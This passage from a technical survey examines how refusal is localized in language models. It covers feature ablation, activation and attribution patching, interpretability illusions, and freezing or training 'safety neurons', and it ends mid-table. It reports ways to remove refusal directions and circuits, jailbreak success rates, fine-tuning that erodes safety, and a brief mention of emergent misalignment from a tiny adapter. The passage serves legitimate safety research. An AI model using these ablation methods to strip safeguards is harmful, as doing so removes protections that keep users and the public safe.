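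The ablations are more informative. Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For both harmful requests and questions about the model, they silenced the 250 features that best distinguished those prompts from ordinary questions. Measured by phrase matching, silencing the harm features at layer 20 reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Silencing the features for questions about the model reduced refusals of those questions from 100% to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Silencing random features had no effect.

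This is a clear crossover, and it avoids a problem with Orgad and colleagues' comparison of refusal and harmful generation. Both tasks here consist of refusing, so a single tendency to refuse can't explain why each lesion affected a different task. However, the researchers chose each set of features for its response to one kind of prompt, which made a crossover more likely.

Scoring the replies differently changes the results. A judge model rated each reply's compliance from 0 to 5 and classified it as a refusal, a deflection (changing the subject or reframing the question) or neither. The last two columns of the table give the percentages of refusals and deflections.

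| Layer | Features silenced and prompts tested | Change in compliance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Harm | +0.05 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 95 / 5 / 0 |
| 9 | Questions about the model | +0.35 | 60 / 35 / 5 | 45 / 40 / 15 |
| 20 | Harm | +0.85 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 70 / 5 / 25 |
| 20 | Questions about the model | +0.20 | 65 / 35 / 0 | 40 / 50 / 10 |
| 31 | Harm | +0.75 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 |
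| 31 | Questions about the model | +0.20 | 65 / 35 / 0 | 50 / 40 / 10 |

At layer 20, each lesion raised compliance on the other kind of prompt by only 0.05. But the intended effect on questions about the model was 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.55, so the compliance results support only half of the double dissociation. The phrase matcher's rate fell from 100% to 35%, but the judge still classed 90% of the replies as refusals or deflections, so the lesion mostly removed the standard wording. These percentages come from 20 prompts of each kind, so one reply changes a percentage by five points.

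At layer 31, silencing the harm features also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65 (interval 0.05 to 1.35), almost as much as the intended effect. Khindkar and Povarova think the layer profiles favor two separate circuits over two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage, but this side effect seems to fit a shared late stage at least as well. The top harm features at layer 9 concern topics such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concern apologies and warnings, which a model could use for any refusal. They tested only three of the model's 42 layers, so the change could begin anywhere between the tested layers.

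Their addition experiment also supports a role for wording. When they added the harmful-versus-ordinary direction to questions about the model, words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.16 for random directions of the same size. The model still refused at least 80% of the time but now gave danger as the reason. The word list included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals. Adding the other direction to harmful requests changed the wording of the responses much less.

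### When measures of refusal disagree

Phrase matching can count a reply as compliance when the model has only stopped apologizing. Arditi and colleagues therefore also had Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, rate every reply as safe or unsafe. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) choose a direction by comparing activations instead of outputs, which avoids the need for phrase lists at that step. Researchers still need to measure behavior to find out what the chosen direction does.

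The first-token margin is sensitive and takes little compute, but Foo and Lee found that it can be a poor predictor of the full reply. They removed the direction at a strongly affected layer in four audio models, then used a classifier to count how many of the original refusals had become harmful answers.

| Model | Original margin | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
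| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

The models' starting margins may explain some of the difference. Subtracting 7.69 from Ultravox's margin leaves 5.43, which still clearly favors refusal, whereas Qwen's margin falls just below zero. This calculation is rough because the original margins and the changes come from separate runs. It also can't explain why about half of Voxtral's refusals did not become harmful answers, even though its margin should have fallen below zero.

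Foo and Lee checked the margin against full-text judgments in Qwen. The two agreed on 97% of replies when the margin was more than 3 from zero, but on only 70% of replies to harmful requests after the lesion, when most margins were close to zero. The margin was therefore least reliable on the replies that mattered most for the experiment. Removing the direction from DeSTA2.5 did not turn a single refusal into a harmful answer, even though the change in margin alone would suggest that refusal depends on the direction about as much in DeSTA2.5 as in Qwen.

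## Patching activations between runs

Projecting out a direction sets one component of an activation to zero, whatever its normal value. Activation patching instead substitutes a value the model computed on another prompt, so a researcher can test one chosen difference between two prompts.

### One experiment, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a certain attention head helps a model refuse. The researcher needs two closely matched prompts, such as "Explain how to steal a bicycle" and "Explain how to paint a bicycle". They should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The first is the "clean" prompt, because it produces the behavior under study, and the second is the "corrupted" prompt. The researcher runs the model three times and measures refusal by how much higher the model scores "Sorry" than "Sure" as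 its first word.

1. In the clean run, the researcher records the head's output. The margin is 4, which favors refusing.
2. In the corrupted run, the margin is −4, which favors answering.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the head's output with the one from the clean run. The margin is 2.

The normalized effect is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

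(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the margin. Repeating the third run for every head shows where in the network patching has an effect, but it can miss heads that matter. Zhang and Nanda (2023) tried this on GPT-2 small in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Given a sentence about Mary and John that breaks off as John is handing something to someone, the model adds "Mary". Earlier work had identified three main heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the effect was measured by the difference between the two names' scores, patching one head at a time detected only one of the three.

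Patching the whole residual stream at one layer, at every position, always gives a perfect score of 1, because the later layers receive exactly what they received in the clean run. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this formally. Such a patch can't show where a behavior is located, so researchers have to patch something smaller, such as one position or one head.

A middling normalized effect can also be misleading. The corrupted run strongly favors "Sure", with a margin of −4. A patch that just breaks the model, so that it prefers neither word, raises the margin to 0. The normalized effect is then 0.5, although the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the score of each answer separately.

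The choice of prompts also determines which parts of the network patching can identify. The bicycle prompts can reveal parts that respond differently to stealing and painting, including a head that only tracks words about theft. Patching between these prompts misses parts that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that detect a request for instructions, even if refusal depends on them.

### Sufficiency and necessity

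Copying clean values into a corrupted run tests sufficiency, and copying corrupted values into a clean run tests necessity. In a necessity test, the effect is the share of the margin that the patch removes, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose patching the same head's output from the painting prompt into the stealing prompt lowers the margin from 4 to 3. The effect is 1/8, or 0.125, compared with 0.75 in the other direction. The head's output can restore most of the refusal margin, but replacing it barely lowers that margin. This would happen if another head carried the same signal.

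"Sufficient" has a limited meaning here because a part's clean value already reflects the work of earlier parts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head's output is still corrupted. Restoring the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run shows that the model needs both the head and the neuron.

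A sufficiency test can therefore favor late parts over the earlier parts that supply their input. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues' 50 late neurons could produce refusals when patched into harmless prompts, even though removing them mostly changed the wording. Joshi and colleagues point out that another set of parts might work just as well.

### What to put in an activation's place

Researchers don't always have a matched prompt to copy activations from. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, lets them set activations to zero instead, but warns that doing so necessarily takes the model outside its normal range.

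Imagine a neuron whose activation is about 10 on harmless prompts and 14 on harmful ones. A researcher who wants to remove its signal on a harmful prompt has four main options:

- **Zero** moves the neuron by 14, although the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is only 4. Later layers may never have received such a value.
- **The mean** over both kinds of prompt is 12. This is closer to normal, but the neuron may rarely take that value on any real prompt.
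- **A value from another prompt**, here 10 from a harmless one, is a value that the neuron does take.
- **An optimized constant** is the fixed value that leaves the model performing best. Zero and the mean are both candidates, so on the prompts used to choose the constant, it can't do more damage than either. Any damage that remains comes from the neuron no longer varying between prompts.

The last three options depend on which prompts the researcher uses. If the mean comes only from harmful prompts, it is 14, and the neuron keeps signaling harm. Similarly, if the researcher optimizes a constant only to preserve refusals of harmful prompts, a value that always signals harm is enough, and the neuron will seem unimportant. The researcher should therefore optimize the constant to preserve both refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones.

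*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) explains how zeroing activations can mislead researchers about where a mechanism is located. Activations are seldom zero, so when performance drops after zeroing, a researcher can't tell whether the model needed the lost information or was disrupted by the unusual value.

The problem gets worse when researchers choose neurons by how much their activations differ between two kinds of input. Some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A neuron with a typical activation of 100 that varies by 4% has a difference of 4, while one with a typical activation of 5 that varies by 40% has a difference of only 2. The method therefore selects the first neuron, and zeroing it shifts its activation by about 100. Models are so sensitive to outlier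 neurons that storing their values less precisely can severely degrade their performance.

Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who selected neurons that responded differently to sentences and to lists of non-words. Zeroing those neurons harmed the models, which AlKhamissi and colleagues took as evidence of a language network. The objection offers another explanation for the damage but doesn't show that it is correct. Zeroing random neurons of similar magnitude for comparison, or replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from another prompt, would help decide between the two explanations. The same objection applies to any study that selects "safety neurons" by activation difference and then zeroes them.

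Corrupting the prompt can also take a model outside its normal range. Some researchers add random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of replacing the words. When Zhang and Nanda did this in GPT-2 small, one head in the first layer seemed to harm performance on the "Mary and John" task, although earlier work had shown that it helps. The head normally detects that a name has appeared before, and the noise largely disrupted that detection. With real replacement words, the head no longer seemed to harm performance.

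Weights are harder to patch than activations because a model has the same weights on every prompt. Hanna and colleagues know of no equivalent of activation patching for weights. The closest may be copying weights between two versions of a model, as Zong and colleagues did. Researchers who prune weights, including Orgad and colleagues, set them to zero, so they need other controls to rule out general damage.

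### Estimating the effects from gradients

Activation patching requires a separate run for each part and each prompt, which is slow in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If a patch would change an activation by δ, and g is the rate at which the margin changes with that activation, the estimated effect is g × δ. The pruning score for weights uses the same approximation, where the change is the removal of the weight.

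The estimate assumes that the margin keeps changing at its initial rate. Suppose the margin depends on an activation a as a − a², and the patch raises a from 0 to 2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimated change is +2, but the actual change is 2 − 4 = −2. A researcher relying on the estimate would think the patch promotes refusal when it does the opposite.

Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the error usually comes from curvature, meaning that the gradient changes as the activation changes. For a single number, the leading error is ½Hδ², where H is the second derivative. In the example, H is −2, so the error is −4, which is the difference between the estimate of +2 and the true effect of −2. Zhang and Wang flag unreliable results by comparing the size of this term with the size of the estimate. If the two are about equal, curvature could cancel or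 reverse the effect. The curvature comes mainly from how later layers respond, so examining the patched neuron alone won't reveal it. In three families of models, curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

Attribution patching can also miss an important part. *AtP* (2024) traces many such misses to attention. Suppose a head compares two tokens and scores the first 8 points higher, giving it 99.97% of its attention. A small change in the scores barely changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero. A patch that reverses the scores would move nearly all the attention to the other token, but the gradient predicts a shift of only about half a percentage point.

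These errors are large in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports only a weak relationship between the estimated and actual effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the actual effects. Averaging over more prompts may not help, because the same part often has a similar error on every prompt. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the actual effects of some parts by patching them on a few prompts, then used the errors they found to correct the estimates for other prompts. This reduced the error in the average effects by 75 to 79% on a factual completion task.

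Researchers often use attribution patching to shortlist parts of a network, which they then test with real patches. This catches parts whose importance the estimate exaggerates, but not parts that it wrongly scores near zero, since those never reach the shortlist. Testing a sample of low-scoring parts would show how often this happens.

Another improvement is to average the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the example, the gradient at a is 1 − 2a. Its average over the five points 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 is −1, and multiplying it by δ = 2 gives the correct effect of −2. Hanna and colleagues used this kind of averaging to find circuits, small sets of connections that can perform a task while the rest of the network receives corrupted values. Each connection, or edge, runs from the output of one head or MLP block to the input of a later one.

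They compared circuits for grammatical tasks with circuits for tasks such as recalling facts, in five models. Two grammatical circuits shared about 15% of their combined edges, hardly more than the 11% shared by a grammatical circuit and one of the other kind. Yet grammatical circuits performed better on other grammatical tasks than on the other kind of task. Edge overlap and performance across tasks therefore suggest different degrees of separation between mechanisms, so a claim about separate circuits for safety behaviors should specify which measure it uses.

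### A refusal circuit in Qwen2.5

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, used the averaged-gradient method to look for the edges that supply the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the refusal coordinate, or how far the residual stream points along the refusal direction at layer 15. The clean run used a harmful prompt with no intervention. For the corrupted run, they used the same prompt but projected out the refusal direction throughout the network.

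A connected set of 699 edges, or 0.268% of the 260,956 candidates before that layer, was enough to reconstruct the coordinate. Keeping clean values only on these edges recovered 98.84% of the difference between the two runs, and corrupting only these edges removed 93.90% of it.

Those percentages describe the coordinate, not the model's replies. To study replies, the researchers tested a different set of edges on 64 harmful prompts. This set contained the 3,000 edges with the highest scores, which did not have to form complete paths from the input.

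| Condition | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 93.8% |
| Refusal direction projected out | 6.3% |
| Clean values kept only on the 3,000 edges | 95.3% |
| Only the 3,000 edges ablated | 20.3% |

Under this corruption, the 3,000 edges are sufficient and largely necessary for refusal. Ablating them also lowered the refusal margin at the end of the prompt from 4.943 to −9.734. Ablating each of three random sets of the same size left the margin between 4.55 and 4.70, so the number of edges does not explain the effect. But as with Orgad and colleagues' random weights, ablating these sets did too little damage to show whether removing other important edges would also disrupt refusal.

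The researchers then kept the 3,000 edges ablated and restored only the refusal coordinate at layer 15, at every token of the prompt. The margin rose to 4.099, so the share of the loss recovered was

(4.099 − (−9.734)) / (4.943 − (−9.734)) = 94.2%,

with a 95% interval of 90.7 to 97.6%. Nearly all of the edges' effect on the margin therefore seems to pass through this one coordinate. Restoring the complete state at layer 15 recovered 100%, as it must.

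Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that their corrupted run shows how the network recovers a coordinate they removed, which may differ from how a harmful prompt produces it in the first place. A matched harmless prompt would be a more natural corrupted run, and a similar change in their sycophancy study required a much larger circuit. The 94.2% figure describes the margin at the end of the prompt, not full replies. They studied refusal in only one model, and they do not claim that all natural refusal depends on a single dimension.

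They also caution that their method returns one high-scoring circuit, which may not be the only one. By searching separately before and after layer 15, they built a circuit of 10,699 edges that preserved refusal in 90.63% of replies. A single search from input to output gave a set of the same size that preserved it in only 51.56%. The number of edges in a circuit therefore depends partly on the search, so 699 does not measure how much of the network is needed for refusal.

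In another experiment, the researchers steered the model against refusal from layer 15 onward. When they let the steering act only through 8,000 selected later edges, refusals fell from 98.44% to 9.38%, close to the 3.13% they got with unrestricted steering. These edges carry the effect of the steering, but the researchers do not conclude that the edges are the only circuit behind ordinary refusals. An intervention can affect the output through a pathway the model does not normally use.

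### Patches that work through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated the problem in a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so the network copies x to the output through the third value.

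Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching only the first or only the second value leaves the output at 1. But patching along the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received 5, although the third value is still 1. The patch uses the difference between the runs in the first value to change the second value, which affects the output through a pathway that the network never uses.

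Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the "Mary and John" task, they trained a direction in one MLP block to carry information about the order of the names. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the block's entire activation, which includes that direction, increased the preference by 8%. The block's output weights ignore at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations, which leaves plenty of room for such combinations. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the weights ignore, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They suggest that the same effect explains why editing a fact can succeed in a layer that does not store it, the puzzle raised by *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

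Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. The test removes the ignored part of a direction and patches again. They argue that the third value in the small network would fail this test, even though everyone accepts that pathway. They calculate that the output after the second patch would reach only 1.8 instead of 5.

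That calculation depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' test rescales this part to length 1 and patches along it, which gives an output of 5. The test can't distinguish the accepted direction from the illusory one in the small network, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden values and both therefore pass. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden values would swap the roles of the two pathways. They argue that in a real transformer the rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

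Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The GPT-2 direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism that one component may contribute only part of a signal, and that three components with a similar effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also point out that each direction in the experiments on facts was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for others. This is a good reason to doubt that those directions represent facts in general, but it doesn't explain why patching part of the GPT-2 block had a larger effect than patching all of it.

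Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching all of it. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so this can happen only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction. Suppose the activations in the two runs differ by (1, 0), and the output responds only to changes in the second coordinate. Patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes has an effect of 0.5, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.5. Training that rewards a larger effect will favor the first direction, even though the actual difference between the runs' activations doesn't affect the output.

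They recommend patching the whole activation at the same place for comparison, because this requires no training. This check would have exposed the GPT-2 direction as illusory, but it can't catch every case. In the three-value network, patching all the hidden values gives 5, the same result as patching the illusory direction, so the check would miss it.

The comparison matters most for refusal directions that researchers train by their effect on the output, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. The direction in Qwen2.5 came from average activations. Restoring it recovered less of the refusal margin than restoring the whole state did, so the result shows no sign of an inflated effect.

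## Restricting fine-tuning to chosen parts

Restricted fine-tuning updates only some of a network's weights to test which parts can learn or lose a behavior. Ablation and patching instead test how a network uses its parts once it has been trained. Training can install a behavior in a part that previously played no role in it, so successful restricted fine-tuning is weaker evidence of where the behavior is located than researchers often assume.

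### Three designs

Suppose a researcher suspects that refusal depends on four neighboring layers of a 32-layer model. They could train only those layers to refuse a new kind of request. If this works, it shows that training can add refusal through those layers, but not that the model's existing refusals depend on them.

Suppose layer 10 computes how harmful a request is, layer 20 turns a high score into a refusal signal, and layer 25 plays no part in either. Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so training layer 25 alone could teach it to cancel the refusal signal, or to read the harm score and add a refusal signal of its own. A layer needs only information about harm and enough influence on the output to do this, and many layers probably have both.

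The researcher could instead freeze the four layers and train the rest on data that normally erodes refusal. If the model stops refusing, changing weights outside the four layers was enough to remove the behavior. The original refusals may still have depended on the frozen layers, because in the example layer 25 can cancel a signal that layers 10 and 20 still produce. If the model keeps refusing, the frozen layers may be the ones that training usually damages, or the remaining weights may have learned too little to disturb refusal.

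In a third experiment, the researcher trains a LoRA adapter in every layer, then removes the update from one layer at a time. If training raised the refusal rate from 10% to 90%, and removing layer 12's update lowers it to 30%, then 60 of the 80 points gained depend on that update. This method locates the change that training made, but not the existing parts of the network that the change relies on, such as the layer that computes whether a request is harmful.

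The shares for different layers don't have to add up to 100%. If layer 12's update writes a signal that layer 20's update reads, removing either one could undo the whole gain. If each update can produce refusals alone, removing just one would undo none of the gain. Keeping one layer's update and removing all the others helps distinguish these cases. Zong and colleagues ran a coarse version of this test by copying either the MLP weights or the attention weights of a safety-trained model into its base model.

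### How capacity can look like location

An adapter on a few layers usually has fewer weights than an adapter on all of them. For a d × d matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank r adds 2dr weights. At a fixed rank, adapting 4 layers instead of 32 cuts the total by a factor of eight, and the researcher would have to raise the rank eightfold to keep the total the same. The table shows the totals for d = 4,096 and one adapted matrix per layer.

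| Layers trained | Rank | Weights added |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 | 2,097,152 |
| 4 | 8 | 262,144 |
| 4 | 64 | 2,097,152 |

Suppose that success depends only on the number of trained weights, not their location. A rank-8 adapter on all 32 layers trains the model to refuse 90% of a new kind of request. A rank-8 adapter on layers 13 to 16 reaches 40%, and one on the other 28 layers, with seven times as many weights, reaches 88%. Any other block of four layers would also have reached 40%, so a researcher would be wrong to conclude from these results that this kind of refusal is located outside layers 13 to 16.

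Comparing MLP blocks with attention blocks has the same problem. Many MLP matrices are roughly d × 4d, and a rank-r adapter on such a matrix adds 5dr weights, compared with 2dr for a d × d attention matrix. At equal rank, the MLP adapter therefore has 2.5 times as many weights per matrix.

Raising the rank to 64 equalizes the number of weights, but much of the extra rank may go unused because a very low rank can be enough. It is safer to run the comparison at both equal rank and equal budget, and to train several other four-layer blocks. If the chosen block beats other blocks of the same size, neither rank nor budget explains its success.

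The researcher also needs to repeat training with several random seeds. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how much refusal weakened when chat models were fine-tuned on harmless data. Between runs that differed only in their random seed, rates of harmful compliance differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. In 4 of 40 model-dataset combinations, only some seeds crossed the study's threshold for weakened refusal. A 10-point difference between two restricted runs could therefore be noise. Full fine-tuning also weakened refusal more than LoRA did, as one would expect if capacity matters, though the two methods differ in other ways too.

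### Editing works in many places

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested whether finding a fact in a network shows where to change it. The researchers used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The researchers then overwrote each fact with a false one by editing a single MLP matrix, and repeated this at different layers.

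Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits generally succeeded no more often at the layers where it had found the fact. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

The average edit scored above 96% of the maximum at every layer tested except the last, which left little variance for tracing to explain. This near-uniform success makes it hard to infer where a fact is stored from where editing works. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editors normally change, yet editing the usual layers still worked. The researchers also restricted fine-tuning to one layer or to five neighboring ones and tried other goals, such as erasing a fact, but tracing never explained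 more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked a similar question about truthful answers. They started from an existing method that trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B. It selects the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to their outputs. This made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. Editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16 heads, of which Wang and Veitch tried 16.

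That control may mislead because the method calculates the fixed vector from the same activations it uses to select the heads, so a head with a poor probe may also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using rank-1 LoRA updates that made true answers more likely relative to false ones. Edits at the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as edits through all the heads, and edits at 16 random heads often did too. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five matched the edit through all the heads, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

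The single-head result is slightly weaker than it sounds. In each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) × Σ Wₕbₕ

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, Wₕ is the part of the output matrix that belongs to head h, and a and bₕ are trained vectors. Wang and Veitch set bₕ to zero for every head they had not chosen, but put no such limit on a. A "single-head" edit can therefore read from every head in its layer and is confined only in where it writes. The experiment shows that many places can control whether the model answers truthfully. It does not show that a single random head contains the information needed to do so.

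Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence of where a behavior is located. This seems right when the only evidence is that the edit worked. If the chosen part consistently beat random parts of the same size under the best available edit, it would at least be an unusually good place to intervene. The selected heads did have a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may affect the probabilities of given answers more than what the model writes.

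Very small updates can have broad effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can induce emergent misalignment. Such an adapter has only 2d weights on a d × d matrix, which seems too few to contain everything a model needs to misbehave on many subjects, so it probably redirects abilities the model already had. Orgad and colleagues' finding that pruning certain weights before fine-tuning limits how far the misbehavior spreads also suggests this. Showing that the adapter's layer is special would require knowing how well the same adapter works at other layers.

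### Training only safety neurons

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) present perhaps the most impressive case of restricted safety training. They used probes to select MLP neurons whose activations distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and grouped neurons that responded to similar prompts. They then trained one shared update per group and froze everything else. The training data paired direct harmful requests with refusals and ordinary questions with answers. They tested the model on 1,000 jailbreak prompts.

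| Method | Average weights trained | Successful jailbreaks, first judge | Successful jailbreaks, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0 | 44.5% | 17.0% |
| Selected neurons | 0.4 million | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Rank-1 LoRA on MLP blocks | 4.1 million | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 1.0% | 3.2% |

These results are averages over ten text models. Training the selected neurons worked better than LoRA with about a tenth of the weights, so the advantage can't come from training more weights. But the advantage almost disappears with the second judge model. Behrouzi and colleagues also don't report a comparison with random neurons grouped and trained in the same way. Given Wang and Veitch's results, that comparison is the most important one for supporting a claim about location.

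Variations on the method show that the number of trained weights matters even when the selected neurons stay the same. When all the selected neurons in a layer shared one update, the rate of successful jailbreaks was 1.5%. Giving each neuron its own update raised the number of trained weights to 5.3 million and lowered the rate to 0.3%. Selecting neurons less strictly also lowered the rate, from 3.7% at the strictest threshold to 0.54% at the loosest. The strictest threshold may have excluded part of a real safety component, but the results would look similar if training simply worked better when it could change more neurons.

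Behrouzi and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, a method by Zhao and colleagues. They say such methods choose neurons by how much the processing of harmful requests depends on them, for instance by deactivating neurons and measuring the effect. SN-Tune trained far more weights (116 million on average), yet jailbreaks succeeded 50.4% of the time, more often than with no further training. If this result holds up, the neurons that ablation identifies as important are not necessarily good to train. However, Behrouzi and colleagues developed a rival method, and SN-Tune might do better with other settings.

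Behrouzi and colleagues also took ten versions of the original models that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine or programming, and trained the same neurons they had selected in the originals. The average rate of successful jailbreaks fell from 53.8% to 0.8%. This is a practical way to restore refusal, but the result doesn't show that the developers' fine-tuning had damaged those neurons, since training them could also compensate for damage elsewhere.

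### Freezing the supposed safety region

After disabling refusal in Llama 2 by pruning, Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing the weights that ranked highest for safety would preserve refusal during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 7B chat model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model no longer refused, again judged by the absence of stock refusal phrases.

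| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 50 or more examples, freezing nearly half of the model had no effect, and freezing two-thirds made little difference. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the original mechanism. Freezing did help with 10 examples, but this may be partly because it left fewer weights free to learn. Freezing the same number of random weights would show how much of the protection came from the choice of weights.

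Other researchers had more success. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues, and a separate group led by Li, preserved safety by freezing the parameters they had identified as critical. It also notes that freezing limits a model's ability to adapt.

The results may differ partly because models that learn less of the new task also lose less of their refusal, whichever weights the researchers froze. Some groups also froze whole layers, while others froze scattered neurons or weights. A fair test would compare refusal rates between models that have learned the new task equally well, and would include models with random parts frozen.

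*Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* protects directions in the activations instead of weights. The method estimates which directions carry refusal, then trains activation edits for a new task, restricting them to be at right angles to those directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, attacks succeeded less often than after standard adapter training or the same editing without the constraint, and accuracy on the new tasks stayed competitive. Ruling out a few directions among thousands removes very little capacity, so this result is better evidence than results from freezing half the weights. It suggests that fine-tuning normally weakens refusal partly by shifting activations along those directions. It can't show which layers compute refusal, for the same reasons that removing a direction can't.

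In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained refusal into other parts of four models. In each model, they identified neurons that refusal depended on and froze them. They then silenced these neurons in stages while training the rest of the model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones, so that by the end it had to refuse without them. Finally, they switched the neurons back on and searched the model again for neurons whose removal would disable refusal.

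The second search was much less successful. The models' answers were scored for harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the worst of five rounds of removal for each prompt. Llama-3-8B scored 0.11, compared with 0.81 for the original model, and Gemma-2-2B scored 0.23, compared with 0.71. Removing the refusal direction also had far less effect than before. Most likely, training had established refusal in parts of the network where ablation had not located it, so refusal depended less heavily on the original neurons.

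The extra safety training may also have strengthened refusal in general, since the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks fell too, from 48% to 18% in Llama-3-8B. Another defense, called circuit breakers, reduced that rate about as much, to 16%. When Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used a second method to choose which neurons to remove, the model with circuit breakers gave answers that scored 0.79 for harmfulness, compared with 0.03 for their own model. With the first method, the scores were much closer, at 0.16 and 0.11. General strengthening could therefore explain much of the protection when neurons are chosen by the first method, but not when they are chosen by the second. Removing the original set of neurons from the finished model would be a more direct test.

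### The same behavior after different training

If training can put refusal in several places, its location should depend on how a model was trained. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe. The third was ORPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts, first to find the five most influential layers and then to test the MLP blocks and leading attention heads in those layers.

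The table shows the component with the largest effect in each model. A positive number means the component supports refusal, and a negative number means the component suppresses it.

| Model | Example answers | Answers with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
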